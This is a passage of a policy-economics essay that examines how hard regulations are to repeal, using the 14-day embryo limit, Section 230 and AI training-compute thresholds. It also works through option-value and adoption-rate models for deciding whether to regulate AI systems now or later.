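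The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists and funders follow, responded in 2021 by taking growing embryos past 14 days off its list of forbidden experiments. It asked for public discussion of whether, and how far, to allow it. The society did not set a new limit, and its guidelines cannot override national law. In November 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days, as the Health Council of the Netherlands had recommended for that country a year earlier. But only Parliament can amend the British act, and the limit in Britain remains 14 days.

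A scientific society changed its guideline five years after the limit first got in the way, but the statute is still unchanged after ten. The regulator itself has asked for the change, so attention is no longer lacking. The obstacle is *v*, because reopening the act would also reopen the argument over whether to allow embryo research at all, and some people who want a 28-day limit have reason to fear ending up with one shorter than 14 days.

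The limit expresses a moral compromise, and no experiment can show that a compromise is unnecessary, so the case is not simply a failure to repeal a useless rule. The limit's scope, however, is out of date. Scientists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble an embryo of about two weeks, and a limit written for embryos made by fertilisation does not clearly cover them.

### Section 230

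A law that frees companies from a duty can be just as hard to change as one that restricts them. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards, so a service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Congress reversed that result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which in essence bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. About 40 million people used the internet then, by the Supreme Court's count, and neither Google nor Facebook existed.

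Judges soon made the protection broader than its text required. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the protection applied even after someone had told the company about a defamatory post, and other courts followed. Congress then reused Section 230's definition of an online service in a 2006 law on internet gambling. The United States wrote a similar protection into its 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, so a simple repeal of Section 230 would now arguably breach it.

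Section 230 has lasted despite attention from leading politicians. In 2020 Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for its repeal, and Trump vetoed a defence bill partly because it left the section in place, but Congress overrode him. The main amendment so far, in 2018, removed the protection for some claims about sex trafficking. Many Republicans dislike Section 230 because they think companies take down too much, and many Democrats because they think companies take down too little. They could agree on repeal only if they didn't mind what followed it. Many websites, including small ones that host reviews or discussions, have also built their operations around the protection and would face lawsuits without it.

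The case also suggests asking whether the critics of any early rule would agree on a replacement. If they would not, *v* can be very low even though most legislators want a change.

### Compute thresholds for AI

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government on any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time. Both thresholds were provisional, and the order required the Secretary of Commerce to update them.

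President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's agreement, although Freitas-Groff notes research finding that presidents repeal few of them. By then, California's legislature had already used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, partly on the ground that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. New York's legislature also chose 10²⁶ for its RAISE Act, while the EU had chosen 10²⁵ for its AI Act.

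The laws differ in what else they catch and in who can move the line:

| Rule | Training operations | What it catches besides one very large training run | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Very large computing clusters | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Models that the European Commission designates for their capabilities or reach; all general-purpose models have lighter duties | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
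| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Models that pass the line through later fine-tuning; developers with revenue above $500 million have extra duties | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California since the amendments | State legislature |

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes the later stages of training, so omitting those stages does not explain why the models fall below 10²⁶.

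Anthropic could still fall under California's SB 53, which covers a company once it has trained a single model above the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Kaplan's words don't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more compute than that. But the duty to publish a safety report at release applies only to models above the threshold, so a very capable model below it can be exempt. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model if it proves unusually capable.

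Anthropic called the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has proposed 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The article reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks relying on 10²⁶ alone had already meant that the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

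David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the change. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden small developers, who can't absorb the costs as easily as large ones. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the claim about leading models, since several of them evidently used far less computing than Sacks supposed. The concern about small developers still stands, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper.

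A rule can stay in force simply because the people it covers hold the evidence against it. Legislators did not have the relevant figures, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Nobody outside the companies could show that the threshold was missing capable models until one company chose to say so.

Revision is at least being considered. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that on December 7 a member of California's legislature introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10²⁵. A second bill, SB 27, combines a 10²⁵ threshold with a spending test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill's limits would apply only to developers who had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year, which largely answers Sacks's worry about small firms.

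So *a* looks high for the 10²⁶ threshold, little more than a year after Newsom signed it into law. Removing compute as a test altogether looks less likely. Both bills keep it, and if training keeps getting more efficient, models will fall below 10²⁵ as they did below 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold would also cover more companies, each of which would then build its compliance around counting operations.

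### When persistence is worth having

Many people who live under a rule want it to last. A company will hesitate to build a testing laboratory that pays for itself over ten years if the testing requirement may disappear in two. It may also delay complying in the hope that the rule will be dropped first. The public may tolerate a worrying technology only because it trusts that a limit will hold. The Warnock committee's 14-day limit seems to have earned that trust for embryo research in Britain, which continued for decades under a law that scientists and regulators could plan around.

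A government can also make rules that are too easy to reverse. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, a tool designed for other purposes, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks, so it did not become entrenched. But other companies could not learn from it what the government would require next time, and the public had little way to check why officials had imposed or lifted it.

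This objection is right about rules that work, but the repeal chance covers only rules that have proved unnecessary. A legislature can want those to go while wanting useful rules to stay. Most ways of making repeal easier, though, make it easier for both kinds of rule. If one official can raise a threshold with a signature, that official can correct an outdated number or give in to a company that finds a good number inconvenient. Anyone estimating *r* should therefore also estimate the chance of losing the rule if it turns out to be useful. A draft that raises both chances by the same amount may be no improvement.

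### What to look for in a draft

The most reliable sign of a low *r* is that only a legislature can change the part most likely to go out of date. A number in a statute's definitions is usually harder to change than the same number in an agency's regulations. American officials relaxed their 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering within a few years, without an act of Congress. It also helps to count the bodies that would have to agree to a change and check whether any of them has changed a comparable rule in the past ten years.

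A second sign that a rule will be hard to change is that the draft doesn't state a purpose someone could check. Without one, nobody can show that the rule has become unnecessary, and its defenders can keep supplying new reasons for it. The draft should also give somebody outside the regulated companies access to the evidence. Otherwise the rule's failure may stay hidden, as it did with training compute.

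An early rule that passes easily may be hard to change later. No laboratory could grow an embryo for 14 days when that limit was proposed in 1984, and no known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when that threshold was set in 2023. Limits like these attract little opposition because they don't yet restrict anyone. By the time they do, other governments have copied them and the public has come to see them as promises.

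Officials should also look for people who will benefit as long as the rule exists, such as certified auditors, licence holders and owners of older products that the draft exempts. Large one-off compliance costs also make a rule harder to change, because companies fight them beforehand but have little reason to seek repeal once they have paid. Recurring costs give companies a lasting reason to question the rule, even if it is a good one.

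A draft's strictness is a poor guide to how hard the rule will be to change. A harsh rule that affects many people may attract enough sustained attention to be repealed, while a mild reporting duty may survive because nobody makes the effort to remove it. Angry opposition at the start is also ambiguous. Critics may keep returning to the subject, but if they want opposite changes, as with Section 230, the rule could still survive.

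## Calculating whether to act now or wait

Someone who has estimated *e* and *r* still has to weigh them against each other. Economists developed most of the method for doing this in the 1970s, for decisions about roads and forests, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### What an open choice is worth

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open while information is still arriving. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea, which they called quasi-option value, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper about developing unspoiled land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. The owner can keep the forest this year and still clear it next year, but can't get it back after clearing it.

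In the OECD's figures, an owner who keeps the forest for good gets a total of 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who keeps it now and clears it later gets 140 either way. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest today would bring in a certain 200. Keeping it for good is worth 190 on average, so a standard comparison, which leaves out the option of waiting to find out, favours clearing it today. But an owner who waits can keep a valuable forest (320) and clear a poor one (140), which is worth 230 on average, so waiting is the best choice.

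The option value is 230 − 190, or 40. It is the average result of choosing after the facts are in, minus the result of the choice that looks best on average beforehand. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this difference can never be negative, because the owner can always ignore new information. The argument doesn't assume that the owner dislikes risk. The owner gains only 30 by waiting, because clearing the forest at once would have brought in 200. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value is distinct from the overall value of information, though the overall value of information sets a bound on it.

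Claude Henry reached a similar result while studying a plan to run the Paris ring road through public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), he proved that planners who replace every uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. Rauchs and Willinger tested whether people behave as his theory recommends in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), and found that subjects took less irreversible positions when they expected to learn more before choosing again.

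Option value depends on learning, however. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance.

### Why lasting harm and sunk costs pull in opposite directions

Clearing the trees is the only irreversible step in the forest example, but a rule usually involves two. The harm it would prevent may be permanent, which is a reason to act early, but the money people spend complying with it can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait. For example, a power company that has fitted filters to its chimneys can't get its money back if acid rain turns out to be mild.

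Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, explains that a society that expects to learn more about climate change may want to emit less today in case the damage proves irreversible, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves useless. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the permanent harm that an early rule avoids a "sunk benefit". Standard cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility, so it can lead to acting too early or too late.

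Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, at a one-off cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and will stay there. Waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage is $30 is better by $87 million than adopting it now, because half the time nobody has to spend the $2 billion. This holds even though the damage prevented by adopting it now has an average present value of $2.5 billion, which is more than the policy costs.

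Fairly modest changes to the assumptions reverse the answer. If 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year instead of 2 percent, acting now is better by $162 million, because past emissions do damage for longer. If instead the government could recover 90 percent of the cost by reversing the policy after ten years, acting now is better by $98 million, and the two options break even when about 75 percent is recoverable. The recoverable share is a portion of the cost, while *r* is a probability, but they affect the calculation in much the same way.

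Pindyck also finds that wider uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting, even though it makes the worst case worse. If the damage per ton will turn out to be $0 or $40, waiting is better by $506 million. If the damage proves severe, the government will want the policy whether or not it waited. It will regret acting early only if the damage proves mild, and the wider range makes that regret larger. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes the opposite case, where controls are easy to undo but pollution isn't. The decision then depends on the possibility of bad news, and more uncertainty calls for earlier action.

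Neither effect is always stronger. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) studies the case closest to that of someone who has only estimates of *e* and *r*. A chance that a government can't scale a policy back later lowers the best initial investment, and a chance that it can't scale the policy up later raises it. If both are possible, the best initial investment may rise or fall.

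Climate models have mostly favoured waiting when they leave out catastrophes. Pindyck's 2006 review describes a model by Kolstad, covering twenty ten-year periods, in which only the sunk cost of equipment mattered. Warming built up so slowly that people could always make up for a late start by cutting emissions a little more, which means *e* was close to zero. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one.

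### A worked example with *e* and *r*

Suppose officials are considering a rule for a new AI system that gives medical advice. Their prior probability that the system is harmful, μ, is 0.2. If it is harmful, the rule prevents harm worth 10 in each period. If it is harmless, the rule prevents nothing. Either way, the rule causes losses of 3 per period, including the benefits patients miss. There are two periods, and officials learn the truth at the start of the second. The discount factor, δ, is 0.9, so they count second-period gains and losses at nine-tenths of their size. Never having a rule has a value of zero.

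In each period, a permanent rule adopted now prevents harm worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average and costs 3. Over both periods, it is worth (1 + 0.9) × (2 − 3) = −1.90.

Now suppose officials are certain to repeal the rule if the system proves harmless, so *r* is 1. They still lose 1 on average in the first period. In the second, they keep the rule only if the system is harmful, in which case they gain 10 − 3 = 7. The expected total is −1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 7 = 0.26, so the rule is just worth having. Without the ability to repeal it, the total would be −1.90, so that ability is worth 2.16.

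Officials who wait avoid the first-period cost and adopt the rule in the second period only if the system is harmful. If a late rule works as well as an early one, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 7 = 1.26, much more than acting now. But if a share *e* of the harm is locked in, a late rule prevents only (1 − *e*) × 10 and still costs 3. If *e* is 0.6, the rule prevents 4, and waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18. Once *e* reaches 0.7, a late rule prevents no more harm than it costs, so waiting is worth nothing.

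The calculation counts first-period harm separately, so *e* covers only second-period harm. Someone who has estimated both *w* and *k* should use only *k* for *e*, because including *w* would count the harm done during the wait twice.

If officials are sure to repeal an early rule that proves needless, acting now loses 1 in the first period compared with waiting, but prevents the locked-in part of the second period's harm. That harm has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, so the early rule saves 1.8 × *e*. Acting now is better when *e* exceeds 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56.

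Repeal is rarely certain. The system has an 80 percent chance of being harmless, and a needless rule that survives causes a further loss of 3 in the second period. The value of acting now therefore falls as *r* falls, and equals 0.26 − 2.16 × (1 − *r*). Even when *e* is 0.7 or more and waiting has no value, acting now is worthwhile only if *r* exceeds about 0.88.

| Locked-in share (*e*) | Value of waiting | Acting now is better if *r* is above | Most worth paying for an immediate test, if *r* = 1 | The same, if *r* = 0.5 |
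|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | Never better | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | Never better | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 2.40 | 2.48 |
| 0.7 or more | 0 | 0.88 | 2.40 | 2.66 |

A repeal chance of 0.88 is very high compared with the rough estimate of 9 percent per decade from Freitas-Groff's close referendums. An executive order or a rule that expires on a set date might have a much higher chance of ending, but an ordinary statute almost certainly wouldn't. With these numbers, officials should not pass an ordinary statute now, even if waiting would make the harm impossible to prevent.

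Officials may also drop the rule even though the system is harmful. If the chance of that is *s*, the early rule loses 1.26 × *s*. A 21 percent chance of dropping a useful rule cancels the whole 0.26, even if officials always repeal a useless one.

The calculation so far treats the two periods as equally long, but a year of research could settle a question that matters for the next four years. If the second period lasts four times as long as the first, its weight rises from 0.9 to 3.6. A rule that officials are sure to repeal if it proves needless then beats waiting once *e* exceeds 0.14. When waiting is worthless, acting now requires an *r* of only about 0.53. A permanent rule does even worse than before, at −4.60. A longer second period therefore makes it more important that people can prevent the harm and undo the rule.

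### What an early test is worth

Suppose a test could reveal today whether the medical system is harmful. Officials would then adopt the rule only if it was needed, and it would work fully in both periods. Acting on the test result would be worth 0.2 × (1 + 0.9) × 7 = 2.66, before subtracting the cost of the test. The most officials should pay for the test is 2.66 minus the value of their best option without it.

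If *e* is 0, they could get 1.26 by waiting, so the test is worth up to 1.40. If *e* is 0.6 and *r* is 1, their best alternative is the early rule, worth 0.26, so the test is worth up to 2.40. If *e* is 0.7 or more and repeal is unlikely, neither alternative is worth anything, so the test is worth the full 2.66.

Information is worth more when a technology quickly becomes hard to change, so fast research is most valuable when the chance to act is about to disappear. The common objection that there is no time for research in such cases applies only to slow research. If a test's results arrive at the end of the first period, officials learn only what they were about to find out anyway.

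No real test is perfect. One that detects half of all harmful systems and never raises a false alarm is worth about half as much as a perfect one, or 0.70 when *e* is 0 and 1.16 when *e* is 0.6 and *r* is 1. Such a test may still be well worth running. OpenAI's attempt to train dangerous versions of its own open-weight model was a test of this sort, since it took place before release, when the company could still decide not to publish.

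The company that owns a product often has little reason to pay for such a test. The test's benefit of 2.66 goes mostly to people who avoid harm or a needless rule because of it, and the company could lose its product if the result is bad. Governments may therefore have to pay for tests or require companies to run them.

People seem to value the chance to learn before they commit. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. It estimated that they would need compensation worth over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement itself to commit to the clean-up straight away instead of taking a year to learn more. However, one small survey about a lake can't show how much the public would pay to learn about AI.

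### When nobody knows the probabilities

The example treats 0.2 as a known probability, but a new capability has no record from which to calculate one. Pindyck's 2006 review concludes that there are no simple rules of thumb for policy under this much uncertainty. The OECD chapter notes that waiting may reveal better probabilities as well as better facts, but that doesn't help someone deciding whether to wait.

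It is often easier to find the priors at which the decision changes than to estimate the prior precisely. With the costs and harms above, and for any values of *e* and *r*, no early rule is worthwhile if the prior is below about 0.18, and even a permanent rule is worth adopting at once if the prior is above about 0.45. The choice depends on how quickly the technology and the rule become hard to change only if the prior is between those figures. If waiting is worthless, that range narrows to between 0.18 and 0.30. Officials who disagree about whether the probability is 5 or 15 percent don't need to settle the question, because an early rule isn't worthwhile at either figure.

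The early rule's advantage of 0.26 disappears if the prior is 0.18 instead of 0.20, or if the rule costs a tenth more than expected. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely, so the advantage is too small to rely on. Testing is the only one of the four choices that clearly holds up under ordinary errors in the inputs. Before subtracting its own cost, the test is still worth about 2.4 with the lower prior and 2.5 with the higher rule cost.

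The National Academies similarly advise American regulators to identify which uncertainties affect the decision before studying them. For AI, regulators might spend less effort on finding a precise prior and more on estimating what a rule would cost. The OECD chapter cites research on Costa Rican forests in which option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than working out basics such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

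### Catastrophic losses

If the possible harm is enormous, the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate. Suppose *H* is 10,000 instead of 10, and the rule still costs 3. A 1 in 1,000 chance of harm would justify even a permanent rule, while a 1 in 10,000 chance would not justify a rule that officials were certain to repeal if it proved needless. Experts can't reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened.

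A more useful question is how much the rule would reduce the chance of catastrophe. To justify a cost of 3, it has to lower that chance by 3 in 10,000 per period, and engineers can at least discuss whether a particular safeguard might do that. Climate research supports this approach. Pindyck's 2006 review finds that the possibility of catastrophe leads to earlier and stricter policies only if the risk rises strongly with pollution. In a model by Clarke and Reed, a catastrophe that is equally likely however much people pollute is a reason to pollute more, since restraint would not reduce the risk. An AI rule may also fail to reduce the risk if the dangerous work continues elsewhere.

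Calculations with averages also treat a loss of 10,000 as exactly a thousand times as bad as a loss of 10. Many people would pay more than a thousand times as much to avoid the larger loss, particularly if nobody could recover from it. But a dislike of risk doesn't always favour acting early when science is advancing. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence", roughly their tendency to save more when the future looks riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. They considered this condition restrictive but plausible.

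Some officials will prefer to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and compare only the options that stay below it. This avoids putting a price on the catastrophe, but someone still has to estimate its probability. A model by Tsur and Zemel, also in Pindyck's review, gives some support to a fixed limit. In the model, if a disaster will happen once pollution passes an unknown level, the best policy keeps pollution within a set range.

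### Who bears the costs

The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, so its result can support a choice that harms one group to benefit another. If the medical system is harmful, patients suffer the harm, while the company that sells the system may bear much of the rule's cost. Waiting is worth 1.26 when *e* is 0, but patients bear the risk during the first period, possibly without having been asked. The review *Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis* raises similar concerns about how costs and benefits are distributed within and between generations.

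Officials can show the results for each group separately and calculate how much extra weight the harm would need to change the decision. If they count harm to patients at one and a half times its money value, *H* rises to 15 and the permanent rule breaks even instead of losing 1.90. Economists can't settle the moral question of whether patients deserve that extra weight, but legislators can argue about it openly. A company that wants officials to wait could also agree to pay anyone its system injures in the meantime, which would give it a reason to look for problems early.

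### Rules that stop the learning

The example assumes that officials learn the truth by the second period whatever they do in the first, which may be wrong if the rule is a ban. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models a technology whose harms people discover only by using it. He contrasts this with work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who allow for learning without use.

If a ban on the medical system prevents all learning, officials know no more in the second period than they did in the first. At best, they repeal the ban then and lose 1 with no benefit. If they keep it, they lose 1.90. A high *r* no longer makes an early rule a good choice, because officials never get the evidence that would justify repeal. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* finds more generally that the case for avoiding irreversible steps can disappear when only an irreversible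 step produces information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

Gans concludes that making companies pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting a technology beforehand, because people can keep using and learning about the technology, and the threat of paying makes companies careful. But in his main model, the harm is never more than twice the gain from one improvement in the technology. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, so his conclusion doesn't extend to the worst AI risks.

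AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps with making a weapon, but it would have been much harder to discover there that users would grow attached to GPT-4o. Officials considering a rule should therefore ask which harms would stay hidden while it was in force. If most would, they should count the lost information against the rule, or allow enough supervised use to keep gathering evidence.

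## Choosing how fast a technology may spread while its harms are being learned

A ban can stop people from finding out whether a technology is harmful, and a full release can leave them unable to act on what they find. Officials can instead let the technology spread partway and decide later whether it should go further. How far to let it spread depends largely on whether people learn about the harm by use (deploying the technology and seeing what happens) or by waiting (relying on time and study without wider deployment).

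### Learning by use and learning by waiting

The economist Joshua Gans compares the two in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), using a model with two periods. In an invented example, schools are considering an AI tutor. If every school uses it for one period, pupils gain a benefit *b* of 1. If the tutor weakens their learning, it also does damage *d* of 4, for a net loss of 3. The prior μ is 0.2 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, as in the medical example.

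A period of full use is therefore worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 on average. If nobody could learn more, every school should use the tutor in both periods, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38.

To model learning by use, Gans assumes that if the tutor is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the end of the first period equals *x*, the share of schools that use it. Discovering the harm lets schools avoid a loss of 3 in the second period. The tutor has a 0.2 chance of being harmful, so being certain to discover any harm is worth up to 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54.

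If schools can drop the tutor at any time, they should all adopt it at once, which gives them the 0.38 plus the whole 0.54, or 0.92. Officials should even accept an expected loss in the first period to get the information, as long as the prior is below (1 + δ)*b* ÷ (*d* + δ*b*), which is 0.39 here. Without learning, they should refuse the tutor at any prior above 0.25.

Now suppose that a school can't go back after adopting the tutor, perhaps because it has let its tutoring staff go. A discovery then helps only the schools that haven't adopted yet, a share of 1 − *x*. The total value is 0.18 + 0.2*x* + 0.54*x*(1 − *x*). The first term is the average gain from full use in the second period, the next is the average gain in the first, and the last is the value of a warning that arrives while some schools can still act on it. The total is highest at

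*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − μ*d*) ÷ (2δμ(*d* − *b*)) = 1/2 + 0.2 ÷ 1.08,

or about 69 percent of schools, which is worth 0.43. If only the warning mattered, half of the schools should adopt, because a larger share would leave too few schools to benefit from a discovery and a smaller share would make one too unlikely. The tutor's average gain of 0.2 justifies going somewhat further. (Gans's draft of January 2024 misprints this formula and the earlier cutoff. Its versions would give 94 percent and 0.61.)

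The answer changes again if schools can learn by waiting. Suppose a laboratory study has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful tutor, however many schools use it. If schools can't stop using the tutor once they adopt it, the total value is 0.18 + 0.2*x* + 0.27(1 − *x*). Going from no schools adopting to all of them adopting gains 0.2 in the first period but loses 0.27 of protection, so no school should adopt yet. If the study finds nothing, they should all adopt in the second period.

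| How officials learn | Best first step if schools can drop the tutor | Best first step if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By use | All schools (worth 0.92) | 69 percent of schools (0.43) |
| By waiting, with a 50 percent chance of detecting harm | All schools (0.65) | No schools yet (0.45) |
| Not at all | All schools (0.38) | All schools (0.38) |

The advice to wait is sensitive to the assumptions: all schools should adopt at once if the study's chance of detecting harm were below about 37 percent, or if the prior were 0.18 instead of 0.20. Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy*, concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, particularly when adoption is reversible. That is a fair summary of the first column, but in the second column an official who starts out optimistic should go more slowly than one who can't learn at all.

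A mildly pessimistic official should sometimes let a technology spread faster when its use will reveal whether it is harmful. At a prior probability of harm of 0.27, the tutor does more harm than good on average, so without learning no school should use it. With learning from use, about 45 percent of schools should try it, even if they can't stop using it, because good news would allow everyone to benefit later. But above a prior of about 0.29, the trial's expected harm outweighs its expected benefit.

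### Partly reversible technologies and small trials

Few technologies fall wholly into one column. An official can account for this by estimating *k*, the share of the remaining harm that late action can't prevent, and including it in the same calculation. With learning by use, the best first step is 69 percent of schools divided by *k*, or every school if the result is above 100 percent. With the laboratory study, waiting is best only if *k* is above about 0.74. With these numbers, a slow start makes sense only if a technology is quite hard to withdraw. A higher prior probability of harm would make caution worthwhile at a lower *k*.

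Officials can often learn from both the laboratory study and the use in schools. If each has an independent chance of revealing harm, a little over a third of schools should start. This is worth 0.49, more than relying on either source alone.

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in step with use, which is probably too pessimistic for harms that are easy to measure. A closely monitored trial in 5 percent of schools with an 80 percent chance of revealing harm would be worth 0.60, clearly more than putting the tutor in 69 percent of schools without close monitoring. Gans's commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar procedure, in which the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses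 the results of any trial to decide whether to release the product or withdraw it.

However, small trials miss rare harms. If a product seriously injures one user in 100,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 3 percent chance of including an injury, while a release to 300,000 users has a 95 percent chance. Small trials also miss harms that depend on how everyone else behaves. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour once it is widely used. An AI tutor might help the pupils in a trial and still lower standards nationally if universities and employers stopped trusting school grades.

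Wide use doesn't guarantee useful lessons either. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models a company deciding when to adopt AI, points out that a company may learn a lot about one fragile system but be able to apply little of it to the next. The same seems true for society. Officials learn little about a chatbot's harms, even with ten million people using it, if nobody records what happens to them.

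### Letting use grow as the fear of disaster fades

Gans wrote partly in reply to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who assume that people learn by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), they model an economy with many sectors, such as education, banking and transport. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back.

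In their example, the prior chance that the technology is the disastrous kind is 20 percent. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Every year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety. After *t* years, the probability that a disaster is still coming is

0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) ÷ (0.2*e*^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8),

where *e* is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not the locked-in share. The probability falls to 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

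Sectors differ in *m*, the damage a sector would do each year after a disaster, as a multiple of its output. A sector should switch to the new technology when this year's gain from switching exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the total loss if it can't. At any moment, sectors with an *m* below what Acemoglu and Lensman call the damage threshold should switch, and the rest should wait. The threshold rises as the fear of disaster fades and the new technology improves.

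In year 30, a sector with an *m* of 2 would gain slightly more by switching to the new technology than its expected loss. The old technology's output grows by 2 percent a year and the new one's by 2.6 percent, so the old one now produces 0.835 for every 1 the new one produces. Switching therefore gains 0.165 this year. The chance of a disaster this year is about 0.26 percent, and the sector has a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. If both happen, it loses the old technology's output, worth 42 in total at a discount rate of 4 percent, and suffers net damage worth another 71. The expected loss is 113 × 0.0026 × 0.5, or about 0.15, so the sector should switch. A sector with an *m* of 3 would face an expected loss of 0.24 and should wait.

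### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, switching gains 0.417 by year 30, more than twice as much as before. But the sector with an *m* of 2 should now wait, because the damage grows along with the technology. Damage that grows by 3.8 percent a year hardly shrinks when discounted at 4 percent, so the total net damage rises from 71 to 500 and the expected loss rises to about 0.70.

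The paper's most surprising result is that faster progress can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities. Better technology makes a mistake more harmful, while most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration, *m* ranges evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors. Full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. Their formula gives the following path:

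| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using the slower-growing technology | Sectors using the faster-growing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Most adoption comes late, after the fear of disaster has largely gone. The faster-growing technology is slightly ahead at 20 years because it becomes useful sooner, but it falls behind later.

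These figures depend heavily on the discount rate. At 5 percent instead of 4, full adoption takes about 36 years with the slower-growing technology and about 32 with the faster one, so faster growth no longer means slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster progress also justifies faster adoption where the damage is smaller than the sector's output. Rapid improvement alone is therefore not a good reason to slow a technology down. The case for slowing it depends on a plausible harm that is larger than the benefit, grows as the technology improves and is hard to escape.

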